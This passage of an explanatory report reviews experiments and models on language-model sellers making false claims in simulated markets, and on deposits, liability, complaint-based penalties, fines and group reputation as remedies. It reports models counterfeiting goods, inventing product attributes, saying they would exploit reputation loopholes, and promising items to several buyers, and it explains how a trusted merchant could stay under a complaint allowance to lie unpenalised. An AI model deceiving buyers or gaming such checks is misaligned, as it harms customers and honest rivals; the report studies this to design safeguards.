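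Buyers also can't normally see another agent's instructions, so anyone can claim "my agent puts customers first". Erlei's earlier experiment, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), suggests that letting buyers read an agent's objective can help. People acting as experts could hand their decisions to a language model with an objective that consumers could read, and considerate experts who did so could outcompete selfish ones. When consumers couldn't see the objective, they trusted language models less than human experts. In an open market, publishing an objective should help only if buyers can confirm that the agent is following it.

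### Liability needs proof

Liability is the only rule that worked well for both people and GPT-5.1, although Erlei and Meub tested it for only one round. Among the students, markets with competition and liability achieved 92 to 96 per cent of the possible gains, depending on whether sellers had reputations. Markets with competition but no safeguards achieved 13 or 14 per cent.

In both experiments, though, the software imposes liability by giving experts no option to leave a problem unsolved. Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability is difficult to impose in real markets because a court has to be able to establish the outcome. A patient may know that the pain is still there but be unable to prove it. The outcome may also depend on the customer, such as whether a patient followed the doctor's advice, and full compensation would give customers less reason to be careful.

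Liability can also drive good sellers out of the market when competition is strong. Student sellers who faced both liability and strong competition earned only about 1.2 a round, less than the 1.6 they could have earned by staying out.

### Money staked on a claim

A deposit ties the penalty to a single claim, so it doesn't require a long record or a lawsuit. In TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market built by Lei and colleagues, ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. GPT-4o, an older model, runs all of them. The platform fixes every price. A high-quality product costs 4 to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. Sellers may label either kind as high quality, and buyers learn the true quality after paying.

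In half of the markets, buyers can judge a seller only by its count of good and bad ratings. In the other half, a seller can also back a claim of high quality with a deposit of 8, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant. A buyer who received low quality can pay 1 to challenge the claim, and the platform then hands over the deposit. The seller keeps the deposit if the claim is true.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
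|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly labelled | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, honestly labelled | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality, labelled high | 6 | −4 |
| The same with a deposit, successfully challenged | −2 | 3 |

Let p be the chance that a buyer successfully challenges a false claim. With a deposit, the false sale earns 6 − 8p on average, which is less than the 4 from an honest high-quality sale if

p > 1/4

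The translation customers who noticed one botched job in four would be exactly at this threshold. In general, the deposit must exceed the cost saved by cheating divided by p. Cheating saves 2 here, so if only one false claim in ten led to a successful challenge, the deposit would have to exceed 20 on a product that sells for 8.

The threshold of one quarter applies to one sale by a seller that could have made the better product. The case closest to a false claim of competence is a seller that can't make it. That seller's alternative to the false sale is an honest low-quality one, which earns only 1, so deterring it requires much better detection, with p above 5/8.

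Cheap goods also allow a seller to make more of them. Each seller in TruthMarketTwin can spend 18 a round on production, enough for nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones. Nine false sales earn 54 − 72p and four honest ones earn 16, so with the whole budget at stake, p has to be above about 0.53. (This assumes that deposits don't use up the production budget.)

All these thresholds can be met when buyers learn the truth immediately and a challenge costs little. Unlike ratings, the deposit also works on the last day of trading and against a seller about to change its name, because the seller loses the money in the same round as the false sale.

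### What the sellers said they would do

Lei and colleagues interviewed each seller in every round of a set of ratings-only markets. For each of five of the weaknesses that Kerr and Cohen had described, they asked the seller to choose between exploiting it and behaving well. They kept the answers out of the sellers' memory. The table shows how often sellers chose to exploit each weakness.

| Weakness | Chose to exploit it |
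|---|---|
| Leaving the market for good | 100% |
| Returning under a new identity | 63% |
| Starting out with no record | 43% |
| Building a record cheaply, to use later | 23% |
| Ratings that arrive late | 16% |

Every seller in every interview said it would sell low quality in a final round, but the questions were hypothetical and included what the seller stood to gain. The question about identity included the claim that the seller's own fraud had earned it many bad reviews, even if the seller had been honest. The question about building a record was whether sellers would cut their prices, which they had no power to do.

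The sellers' behavior partly supports the answers. In these markets they listed an average of 132 low-quality products as high quality per run, about a quarter of everything they offered, and took a new identity about 11 times. They still cheated far less than they could have. If all ten sellers had spent every budget on false listings, they would have sold 900 such products per run.

A seller interested only in profit would have done just that, because the ratings had no financial consequences. The buyers had more money than they needed and bought every product on offer, whatever its rating. But the sellers' instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The experiment therefore shows how GPT-4o behaves when it is told that ratings might affect sales, but not how well ratings restrain a seller that learns from its sales.

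### What the deposits changed

A separate comparison used five runs of each kind of market. Deposits reduced counterfeit sales (low-quality products sold as high-quality) from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from 13 to 3 per cent of all sales. Sellers' total profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625 and buyers' total gain from 776 to 1,485, mainly because sellers made many more high-quality products.

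It is less clear that the threat of losing the deposit caused this. The profit totals match the number of sales only if all 14 remaining counterfeits earned the full 6, so apparently no seller ever forfeited a deposit. Deposits were also voluntary and everything sold, so a seller could label a product falsely, leave out the deposit and still find a buyer. Sellers mostly stopped using this most profitable form of cheating, although it was as available as before.

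GPT-4o may have reasonably predicted that buyers would avoid claims without a deposit, or it may have responded to its instructions, which now covered honest advertising and the penalties for misleading claims. Lei and colleagues found that the sellers' written reasoning shifted from repairing their reputations to making good products and describing them truthfully, which is consistent with either explanation. A market in which buyers lose little by being selective would help to distinguish the two.

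### A price war and a chance to talk

Lei and colleagues also tested the sellers under pressure. They opened a message channel between the sellers and posted one of three pieces of bad news in it: a rise in the platform's fees, a price war among competitors, or an urgent loan repayment. The table gives the average number of counterfeit sales per run.

| Situation | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
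|---|---|---|
| No channel or bad news | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Urgent loan repayment | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Deposits made little difference during the price war. The gap of 1.8 is much smaller than the typical variation between runs, which was 6.6 without deposits and 7.8 with them. Lei and colleagues suggest that deposits are weakest when competition squeezes the profit from honest sales. Competition could well do that in a real market, but it didn't here, because the platform's prices stayed fixed and the price war appeared only in the message. An honest high-quality sale still earned 4, and a successfully challenged false one still lost 2.

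Under ratings alone, counterfeit sales were about 80 per cent lower when sellers could talk to one another, even though they had also just received bad news. That is a larger fall than deposits produced when sellers could not talk. The sellers may have encouraged one another to be honest, or the messages may have distracted them from cheating. Lei and colleagues never let sellers talk without also posting bad news, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

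The ratings-only markets also varied widely for no obvious reason. The runs with interviews averaged 132 false listings and the later ones 45.8, under what seem to be the same rules. It is believable that deposits reduce counterfeit sales, since sales were lower with deposits in all four comparisons, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Neither this experiment nor Erlei and Meub's seems to have been repeated with a newer model, and GPT-4o was already old when Lei and colleagues used it.

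### Language-model sellers and human buyers

Some earlier evidence comes from *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025), in which 250 people bought from automated sellers, which Lei and colleagues identify as language models. The sellers deceived the buyers when ratings were the only safeguard, and deposits limited the deception.

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a manuscript by the same researchers, describes the rules of what appears to be the same experiment. Each buyer played seven rounds, and half of the buyers were in a market with deposits. After each round, sellers could change their brand name for free to erase a bad record. A product with a deposit sold for 12 instead of 10, which gave honest sellers a reason to offer a deposit.

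By the manuscript's formula, the deposit of 8 was too small to make a caught cheat lose money. A low-quality product cost 2 to make, so the cheat still earned 12 − 2 − 8 = 2. But an honest seller with a deposit earned 6, so a seller able to make the better product did worse by cheating. The buyer lost only a small fee for the challenge.

Offering a deposit was associated with about 0.31 more sales of a product per round, compared with 0.16 for each additional point of net rating. A deposit was therefore worth about two good ratings, which does not support the manuscript's description of deposits as nearly twice as effective as reputation. A deposit is still valuable to a newcomer with no ratings, and products with deposits made their first sale more than three rounds earlier. As in TruthMarketTwin, the software had access to the true quality of every product, so a buyer with a valid complaint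 never had to prove it.

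## Language-model merchants penalised on the evidence of complaints

A real platform often doesn't know the true quality of its sellers' products, whereas the software in the deposit experiments had that information. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) design a penalty that a platform can impose on sellers when its only evidence is customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. They test it on language-model sellers that write their own product listings.

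### Invented attributes

The simulated market uses real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. Each merchant competes with rivals that sell nearly the same thing. It sees its rivals' current listings and some of its own product's true attributes, such as materials and certifications, then writes its own listing. Four models play the merchants: the open Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the closed GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. All four are much less capable than current models.

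Yang and colleagues measure invention as the share of a merchant's added claims that the product's full catalogue record doesn't support. Suppose a product has ten true attributes and the merchant sees six. If the merchant adds five claims, of which two match hidden attributes and three match nothing in the record, its invention level, f, is 3/5, or 60 per cent. A merchant whose only added claim is false scores 100 per cent, so f doesn't measure how many false claims buyers read. The measure also misses guesses that happen to be true, and it counts a real feature as invented if the catalogue left it out.

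Under competitive pressure, the models invented between 63 and 80 per cent of the claims they added, even though their instructions told them to list only attributes the product had. (The paper's abstract describes this as a majority of listings, but the paper defines the figure as a share of added claims.) Rewording the honesty instruction as a polite request, a strict rule, an ethical appeal or a checklist made little difference. A warning that false claims would bring complaints and a worse reputation reduced invention more, but only in the closed models. When the merchants' stated aim was to beat their rivals, the warning brought GPT-4.1-mini down to 48 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash to 43, while Gemma and Llama stayed at 81 and 72.

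The pressure came from the prompt, which partly contradicted the request for honesty. One version told merchants that their only objective was to be more attractive than competitors. The other told them that leaving out any attribute a top rival listed would lose the sale, and ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers." A model could reasonably have taken the honesty instruction for one of those disclaimers. The figures therefore show which of two conflicting instructions these models followed, not that asking for honesty fails in general.

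Newer models invent much less when nothing in the prompt discourages honesty. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote descriptions for twenty real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. The model selling each tool saw a sample of the tool's output and was told only to get the tool chosen more often. By the last round, Gemini 3.8 Flash's descriptions claimed an average of 4.7 data fields that were missing from the sample for Amazon tools, and 3.3 for Instagram tools. For Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the average was at most 0.8, close to the 0.5 in the vendors' own Amazon descriptions.

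Gemini's sellers were the exception. They copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly picked whichever came first in the list. On Amazon, the share of questions that buyers got answered fell from 89 to about 30 per cent, roughly what they would get by choosing at random. Adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return largely fixed the problem.

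Models that rarely make one kind of false claim may still make another kind often. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' *BazaarBench* (2026), five models traded second-hand goods under instructions to describe them truthfully. Across 15 simulated weeks of trading, they tried to overstate an item's condition 9 times, but tried to promise one item to several buyers 71 times. When the models were instructed to exploit other traders, GPT-5.4's attempts to overstate condition rose from 2 to 677, while GPT-5.5's went from 4 to 3.

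### What the platform sees

A platform that could check each claim would simply punish the false ones. Yang and colleagues' platform can't, so it relies on D, the share of a merchant's customers who complain in a round:

D = p_det(r) × H + p_false × (1 − H) + noise

H is the harm, roughly the share of customers misled by invented attributes. It equals the invention level f multiplied by an exposure term that grows with the merchant's reputation r, because a trusted merchant reaches more buyers. The detection probability, p_det, is the chance that a misled customer complains, and p_false is the chance that a satisfied customer complains by mistake.

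Suppose a merchant misleads 60 per cent of its customers. A quarter of the misled customers complain, as do 5 per cent of the others. The complaint rate is then 15 per cent plus 2 per cent, or 17 per cent of all customers, and the platform can't tell which complaints are justified.

Detection also depends on reputation. Yang and colleagues assume that customers scrutinise a merchant's claims less as its rating improves, so the same lie draws fewer complaints.

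The platform turns complaints into a reputation between 0 and 1, which it shows as a rating of up to five stars. After each round it becomes

r + ρ(1 − r) − P

where ρ is the recovery rate, the share of the gap to a perfect reputation that closes each round, and P is the penalty. The result can't go below 0 or above 1. Merchants with better reputations sell more, so a penalty costs them sales in later rounds.

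### Why a flat penalty hurts honest merchants

The simplest penalty is proportional to complaints, P = cD. An honest merchant misleads nobody, but still draws complaints at the rate p_false. Its reputation stops falling when recovery balances the penalty, at ρ(1 − r) = c × p_false, which gives

r = 1 − c × p_false / ρ

With c = 3, p_false = 0.05 and a recovery rate of 0.5 (chosen for illustration), an honest merchant loses 0.15 of its reputation score each round before recovery. Its reputation starts at 1, falls to 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74, and eventually settles at 0.70, or three and a half stars. With a recovery rate of 0.25, its reputation would settle at two stars.

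Reducing c also helps merchants that deserve to be penalised. At c = 1, the honest merchant's reputation settles at 0.90. If the merchant with 17 per cent complaints keeps the same complaint rate, its reputation settles at 0.66, instead of falling to zero as it would at c = 3. Until it reaches zero, its reputation always falls 3.4 times as far as the honest merchant's, so no value of c penalises justified complaints without also penalising mistaken ones.

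### An allowance for mistakes

The penalty that Yang and colleagues propose, called CARP, is

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The allowance τ is the complaint rate that the platform allows without penalty. It is set at about 7.5 per cent, which is 1.5 times the 5 per cent rate for honest merchants. An honest merchant at 5 per cent incurs no penalty, while a merchant at 17 per cent is penalised for the 9.5 points above the allowance.

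The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for merchants with better reputations, to compensate for the complaints their customers don't make. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for each excess complaint is 4.6 times as large for a five-star merchant as for a merchant with no reputation. The scale c sets the overall severity.

Yang and colleagues compared this rule with six others in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds, repeated 30 times for each model. The table shows the share of normal sales that honest merchants kept.

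| Rule | Honest merchants' sales |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| CARP | 100% |
| Beta reputation score | 96% |
| Average that favours recent complaints | 96% |
| Alarm when excess complaints accumulate | 96% |
| Flat penalty, c = 3 | 91% |
| CARP without the allowance | 89% |

Consumer harm here is the share of buyers who chose a listing they would have rejected had they seen its true attributes. CARP did best with all four models on a combined measure of damage, which adds consumer harm to the share of sales that honest merchants lost. Counting a deceived buyer and a lost honest sale equally is debatable, and honest merchants lost only 4 per cent of their sales under the beta score.

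The allowance protects honest merchants on average, but a small merchant's complaint rate varies widely between rounds. With 20 customers, two mistaken complaints produce a rate of 10 per cent. If each satisfied customer has a 5 per cent chance of complaining, an honest merchant with 20 customers will exceed the allowance in about 26 per cent of rounds, compared with about 4 per cent for one with 200. The perfect score in the table suggests that the simulated noise was mild.

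The platform must also know how often satisfied customers complain. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating this from the merchants with the fewest complaints, which works if nearly honest merchants are the largest group. If most merchants invent attributes, even the best might have complaint rates of 10 per cent. The platform would then set the allowance at 15 per cent and leave much of the lying unpunished.

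### How trusted merchants can escape

The value of λ depends on an assumption about how quickly detection falls as reputation rises. The platform can't measure this from complaints because it never learns which customers were misled. Yang and colleagues leave estimating it from audits to future work. The value they use implies that misled customers are 4.6 times as likely to complain about an unknown merchant as about a five-star one.

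If detection does fall that far, the allowance can cancel out the extra severity. Suppose a quarter of an unknown merchant's misled customers complain, in line with the translation customers who noticed one botched job in four. For a five-star merchant the figure would be 25/4.6, or 5.4 per cent. Even if that merchant misled every customer, its complaint rate would be below the allowance of 7.5 per cent, so its penalty would be zero, and multiplying that by 4.6 would still give zero. To catch this merchant, the platform would need at least 35 per cent of an unknown merchant's misled customers to complain.

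Yang and colleagues calculate how much harm a cheating merchant could do without penalty by keeping its complaint rate exactly at the allowance. The harm is 0.023 in their standard setting and 0.088 when detection drops to 0.3. These figures seem to leave out the fall in detection, because 0.3/4.6 is only 0.065, again below the allowance. Even if every misled customer of an unknown merchant complained, a five-star merchant could make 15 per cent of its additions false without penalty. This favours sellers like those in Kerr and Cohen's market who built a good record in order to exploit it.

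The language models were poor at exploiting the allowance. When told that the platform forgave a small rate of complaints and that they should stay just below it, they invented 47 to 77 per cent of their additions and their reputations collapsed. Consumer harm was 0.24 to 0.35 under CARP, about the same under the beta score and the recency-weighted average, and 0.52 to 0.71 under the rule that waits for excess complaints to accumulate. The merchants had to discover the size of the allowance by trial and error, and a more capable merchant with more rounds might find it.

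The equation generates the complaints in this market, so rivals can't file false ones. In a real market, a competitor could push an honest merchant with 200 customers and 10 mistaken complaints over the allowance by filing only six false ones.

### A note after a loss

Lower ratings protect buyers by sending them elsewhere. Yang and colleagues also wanted the penalty to make merchants more honest, so they added a note to a merchant's prompt whenever its reputation had fallen. Without mentioning honesty or false claims, they told the merchant that whatever it had changed in its last listing was hurting it, and to "Reverse that specific change this round." In a second version, the note stayed in the prompt after the first fall, and they told the merchant not to bring the change back.

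To separate the effects of the penalty and the note, they compared merchants under four conditions. In two of them, lying carried no penalty because reputation stayed high whatever the merchant claimed. Some merchants received a placebo, a neutral note asking them to review how they had organised their listings. It matched the real note in length and timing. The last row below gives results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for the version of the real note that stays in the prompt.

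| Comparison | Fall in the invention level, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Placebo against no note, lying free | −4 to 2 |
| Lying costly against lying free, placebo in both | About 0 |
| Lying costly with the real note, against lying free with the placebo | 57 ± 3 and 62 ± 4 (open models), 17 ± 4 and 34 ± 4 (closed models) |

The penalty alone hardly changed what merchants wrote. Adding the note made a large difference, especially for the models that invented most. With the first version, merchants stopped inventing while their reputations were falling and started again once their reputations recovered. The lasting version kept Llama's rate of invention at 20 per cent and Gemma's at 16 per cent.

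Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because merchants lied freely when lying had no penalty and stopped when it lost them sales. The placebo rules out the possibility that any prompt to reflect would have worked. But the real note contains an order to undo the last change, so the merchants may simply have obeyed it. Giving the real note to another group whose sales stayed high could settle this. If those merchants also stopped making things up, the actual loss of sales would be irrelevant.

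Stating the rule was much less effective than the note. In another test, the prompt in every round included an explanation that claims the merchant couldn't back up would lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. The invention level stayed near 50 per cent, compared with 6 to 31 per cent with the note. This comparison has the same weakness, because only the note included instructions on what to do.

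The merchants' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. With the note, 62 to 80 per cent of their explanations linked a fall in reputation or sales to a claim they had added, compared with 27 to 69 per cent with the stated rule. Such explanations were almost absent when lying carried no penalty, but reputation never fell in that condition. The note also already contained most of the explanation.

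In practice, the platform controls the rating and the merchant's owner controls its prompt. An owner would have a reason to install the note only if it raised sales. A platform could send similar text with each new rating, but the owner's software could remove it. Without the note, these models would presumably behave like the merchants who faced the penalty and received the placebo, losing reputation while continuing to invent. The loss of reputation still helps buyers if they can switch to an honest merchant, but not if every merchant invents. The note could also mislead an honest merchant that added a true attribute just before a run of mistaken complaints, because its instruction would be to remove that attribute.

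### How realistic the buyers are

Yang and colleagues tested whether false features attract buyers by showing four language models two listings for the same product, one with false features added. The models chose that listing at least 80 per cent of the time, and almost always when it had several false features. This is a sensible choice for a buyer who trusts listings and sees no ratings, so the result doesn't show how a more suspicious buyer would choose.

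Simulated buyers can make similar choices to real ones. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained small models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. The customers chose one trained model's pitches over the original model's about 56 per cent of the time, and human participants did so in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. Training raised the share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product, but only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. The simulated and human buyers therefore agreed mostly about persuasive writing, and the result is weak evidence of how people react to invented features.

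### When fines do harm

A regulator could fine sellers for false claims instead of lowering their reputations, but a bigger fine does not always help honest sellers. In *Regulating Product Communication*, Janssen and Roy (2019) show that some fines leave honest sellers worse off and reduce the total value of trade.

In the model, two firms compete, and each privately knows whether its product is of high or low quality. Buyers see each firm's price and any claim it makes about quality. A firm pays to make a claim that buyers will notice, and it also pays a fine if the claim is false.

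Suppose a low-quality product costs 20 to make and is worth 60 to a buyer, while a high-quality one costs 30 and is worth 90. Each firm is equally likely to have either, and making a claim costs 2. The table applies Janssen and Roy's formulas to these numbers. All amounts are averages per customer. "Value lost" is the shortfall from a market in which buyers always get the best available product and nobody spends money on claims.

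| Fine | Value lost | High-quality firm's profit | Low-quality firm's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 35.5 |
| 25 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 45 |

With no fine, nobody believes firms' claims, so a high-quality firm shows its quality by charging 80. A low-quality firm doesn't gain by copying that price, because it can sell more by charging 50 or less. When the two kinds of firm compete, buyers choose the cheaper product, although the better one would create 20 more in value.

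A fine of 4 makes claims believable enough for high-quality firms to pay for them and cut their price to 56. Low-quality firms respond by charging 26 or less and still win the customer. Buyers pay less but get the same products as before, and the money spent on claims is wasted.

A fine of 25 is enough to stop a low-quality firm from lying even when it earns nothing. High-quality firms can then charge 50 or less and win the customer, and the only remaining loss is the cost of the claims. But if a claim cost between 10 and 22.5, any fine large enough to have an effect would reduce total value.

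No firm makes a false claim in any row of the table. The fine changes what buyers believe, which changes how firms compete. Even with the large fine, the high-quality firm makes less profit than it would with no fine. Janssen and Roy point out that honest firms may therefore join dishonest ones in opposing fines. The problem depends on competition, because with a single seller a high fine is always best.

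For agents, the effect of a fine depends mainly on how much a claim costs to make. A description in a tool directory costs almost nothing to write, so little money would be wasted on claims and a large fine should help. If buyers expect each claim to come with an expensive independent test, a moderate fine could push every competent agent to pay for tests without winning more work. Fines based on mistaken evidence add to the cost. If one honest claim in twenty were wrongly fined 25, a high-quality firm's cost of making a claim would rise from 2 to 3.25.

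Other models also support tolerating some false claims. In *False advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2018), the best policy under some conditions permits some of them, even though they influence rational buyers. *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising* (Corts, 2014) considers firms that know only how good their product is likely to be and would have to pay to find out for certain. It can be better for a promising firm to make a speculative claim than to pay for that knowledge. For example, a translation service might never have tested itself on a contract, but probably be good at them. A severe enough penalty would make it pay for a test or stay silent, even if most buyers would have been happy with its work.

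## What repeated deception does to trust across a population

Fines, bad ratings and lost deposits fall on the seller who made the false claim, but the claim also harms other agents. A buyer who has paid for a useless translation, and can't tell good services from bad ones, has a reason to distrust the next service even if its seller has never exaggerated. Several models trace this damage through a population. An economic theory of group reputation and a study of eBay concern the quality of people's work, so they apply fairly directly to claims of competence. The other models concern lies in general, in which agents misreport what they have contributed, what they think or whom they plan to attack.

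### Liars who pass for contributors

Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, treat shared knowledge as a public good. Suppose that translation services keep a joint glossary of legal Finnish. Checking an entry costs a service 1 and creates 3 in value, which all the services share equally, including those that checked nothing. If F of 100 services contribute nothing and none stays out, each one receives

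3 × (99 − F) / 99

before its own costs. The population has 100 agents, and five of them play at a time. Each agent follows one of these strategies:

- A cooperator contributes, and pays a small tax to support the agents who police the game.
- A defector openly contributes nothing.
- A deceiver contributes nothing but pretends to contribute.
- A loner stays out and earns 0.3.
- A punisher contributes and penalises defectors. Peer-punishers pay for each defector they punish, while pool-punishers pay a fixed 0.7 in advance.
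- An interrogator contributes, questions the agents who appear to cooperate, and penalises the deceivers it finds.
- A hybrid is an interrogator that also punishes defectors, by either the peer or the pool method.

Punishers can't touch deceivers, because deceivers look like cooperators. Pretending does have a cost. With the paper's settings it is

0.5 × n × d + 0.4 × i

where n is the number of agents who seem to contribute, d is the share of the population that openly defects, and i is the number of interrogators. This is then multiplied by 4/99, the chance that any particular agent is in the same group of five.

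The first part of the formula comes from a psychological theory that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Sarkadi and colleagues measure trust as the share of agents who don't openly defect. Deceivers therefore add to the trust they exploit, and if nobody defects openly or investigates, they lose nothing by deceiving.

The table applies these formulas to a population of 89 policing agents, 10 deceivers and one defector.

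| Agent | Payoff if the 89 are peer-punishers | Payoff if the 89 are peer hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Policing agent | 1.64 | 1.34 |
| Deceiver | 2.65 | 1.21 |
| Open defector | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Ordinary punishment makes defecting worse than staying out, which earns 0.3. But deceivers earn 1 more than punishers, and only investigation removes that advantage.

### When deceivers take over

Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. A parameter s sets how strongly they respond to payoff differences, and agents occasionally switch to a random strategy. Sarkadi and colleagues ran each version of the game 1,000 times for 100,000 rounds, starting with a population of defectors. These are the average shares of each strategy when agents always copy the one that earns more. Loners make up the rest.

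| Policing available | Contributors | Defectors | Deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher, deception impossible | over 99% | 0% | none |
| Both kinds of punisher | 19.5% | 32.4% | 29.4% |
| Pool-punishers and separate interrogators | 18.7% | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| Peer-punishers and separate interrogators | 20.3% | 34.9% | 25.1% |
| Pool hybrids | 13.4% | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Peer hybrids | 77.0% | 9.6% | 6.3% |

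Once agents can deceive, contributions collapse, and open defectors end up outnumbering deceivers. The payoffs suggest that agents copy deceivers because deceivers earn more than punishers, and that open defection becomes safe as punishers become scarce. Defecting openly then takes less effort than deceiving, since a defector doesn't have to convince anyone.

Peer hybrids restored cooperation, but according to the formulas, this takes a large number of them. If nobody defects openly, a deceiver earns less than an ordinary cooperator only when more than 63 of the 100 agents are hybrids. If everyone else is a deceiver, hybrids earn more than deceivers only when there are at least 87 hybrids. Each agent also has an incentive to leave the investigating to others, because an ordinary cooperator in the second column of the first table would earn about 1.65, compared with a hybrid's 1.34.

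Fewer investigators are needed when the penalty for deception is heavier. If it were ten times as large, seven would be enough to make deceiving less profitable than cooperating. Sarkadi and colleagues found that heavier penalties considerably increased cooperation when peer hybrids were available. With pool hybrids, cooperation began to rise only once the penalty exceeded 800, a thousand times its normal value.

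They conclude that decentralised, case-by-case investigation is better than central policing. Much of this advantage comes from the costs the model assumes. A pool hybrid pays 0.7 in every game for the ability to punish defectors, even if there are none. A peer hybrid's corresponding cost is about 0.03 for each defector in the population, so it would reach 0.7 only with about 25 defectors. The model also doesn't allow for a few inspectors whose cost is spread across all members, an arrangement a real marketplace could use.

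The recovery to 77 per cent is fragile as well. With s set to 1,000, which Sarkadi and colleagues call weak or intermediate imitation, peer hybrids raised the share of contributors only to 27.8 per cent, and 49.3 per cent of agents were still free-riding. This is puzzling, because the two imitation settings gave nearly identical results in every other version of the game. Models of this kind usually set the probability of copying another agent at

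1 / (1 + exp(−s × gap))

where the gap is the difference in payoffs. If this model does the same, an s of 1,000 makes agents copy a strategy that earns just 0.01 more over 99.9 per cent of the time. That is hardly weak imitation, and it is unclear why removing the last trace of hesitation should nearly triple cooperation.

The finding that deception spreads when it puts little burden on the deceiver seems more dependable. When Sarkadi and colleagues gave deceivers the highest possible communicative skill, deception became stable even against peer hybrids. *Information-theoretic models of deception*, which simulates the spread of fake news with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, also found that the burden of deceiving strongly influenced whether deceivers could establish themselves and survive.

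### Separating lies, bullshit and deception

The 2021 game has only one dishonest strategy besides open defection. *The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) distinguishes lies, bullshit and deception, and models how they evolve in agent societies. Each requires something different of the speaker, so the effort needed to falsely claim competence probably depends on which one the agent uses.

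Sarkadi (2024) stresses in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* that deception is intentional. It also takes effort, because the deceiver must keep track of both the truth and what the target believes. The cost formula in the 2021 game represents this effort.

A bullshitter never looked up the truth and so has none to conceal. If this makes bullshit easier to produce than deception, one would expect it to spread more easily. An interrogator who looks for signs of concealment might also find none, and would do better to test the claimed skill directly, for example by asking a translation service to translate a page.

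In the 2021 game, a deceiver always passes for a cooperator unless an interrogator catches it, so the game doesn't cover lies that fool nobody, such as puffery. It also doesn't cover a sincere overclaimer, which believes it has contributed and so doesn't bear the strain of pretending, even though its glossary entry is still wrong.

### What honest agents pay

In the glossary game, an agent that stops contributing saves 1 and destroys 3 in value, so every participant loses about 0.03. Honest agents also have to support policing, either by paying the tax or by investigating themselves. When nobody investigated deception, raising the tax increased the share of deceivers, because it reduced the payoff from cooperating without making deception riskier.

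The game probably understates the harm, because it treats a false contribution the same as no contribution. A translator who finds no glossary entry for a term will look elsewhere, but one who finds a false entry may use it in a contract.

Honest agents also lose when others stop believing them. Good agents may leave a market that pays everyone an average price, as in the market for lemons. Clients who get little good advice may also find it harder to recognise bad advice, as Staab and Caminada suggested about ill-informed consultants. Suspicion can spread even when nobody has exposed a lie. Sprigings, Brown and ten Brinke (2023), in *Deception is associated with reduced social connection*, studied 776 people in video conversations, 416 in text conversations and 399 in a survey. People who lied tended to assume that others were lying too, which made it harder for them to form social connections.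 The study looked at people's social interactions rather than sales, but a seller who overclaims might similarly discount its rivals' honest claims.

### How a group's past lowers the reward for honesty

Honest newcomers can inherit distrust that they did nothing to cause. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993 working paper; revised journal version 1996) explains how this can happen even if the newcomers are no different from the people before them. Its main example is corruption, but the model fits any group whose members can do a job properly or cheat on it.

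In each period, an agent meets a new buyer, who offers it either a large job or a small one. The buyer gains more from a large job if the agent is honest, and loses more if it cheats. The buyer has some chance of learning that the agent has cheated before. If the buyer hears nothing, it has to judge the agent by how the group generally behaves.

In Tirole's model, honest agents never cheat, dishonest agents always cheat, and opportunists cheat when they gain from it. As an illustration, suppose that 40 per cent of translation services are honest, 10 per cent are dishonest and 50 per cent are opportunists. Nine in ten services survive to the next period, and new ones with the same mix of types replace the rest. A buyer who offers the large job instead of the small one gains 20 if the service behaves honestly and loses 80 if it cheats, so the buyer offers the large job only when at least 80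 per cent confident that the service will behave honestly.

For the service, a large job pays 20 more than a small one, and cheating on either brings in an extra 5. A buyer has a 50 per cent chance of finding out if the service has ever cheated. In this simple version, that chance is the same after one offence as after ten. A service that cheats once therefore has nothing more to lose and keeps cheating. It gains 5 in every period, but from the next period on it loses 20 half the time. Honesty pays if

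gain from cheating < β × x × extra pay for a large job

where x is the buyer's chance of finding out, and β is the value today of one unit of income next period, allowing for the chance that the service won't survive. With β at 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 8. The gain from cheating is only 5, so the opportunists stay honest.

Two outcomes are then possible. If opportunists are honest, a service with no known offences has a 94 per cent chance of being honest. Buyers offer it large jobs, which gives it a good reason to keep its record clean. If opportunists cheat, that chance is only 55 per cent. Buyers then offer only small jobs and a clean record earns nothing extra, so opportunists have no reason to be honest. Services that are honest by nature lose 20 in every period.

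### How a temporary shock becomes permanent

Suppose the market starts in the good outcome, but for one period cheating is so profitable that every opportunist does it. Conditions return to normal the next period, but the opportunists keep cheating because their records are already damaged. One might expect trust to return as new services gradually replace them.

Suppose that every opportunist who arrives after the shock behaves honestly, which gives trust its best chance. After t periods, the probability that a service with a clean record is honest is

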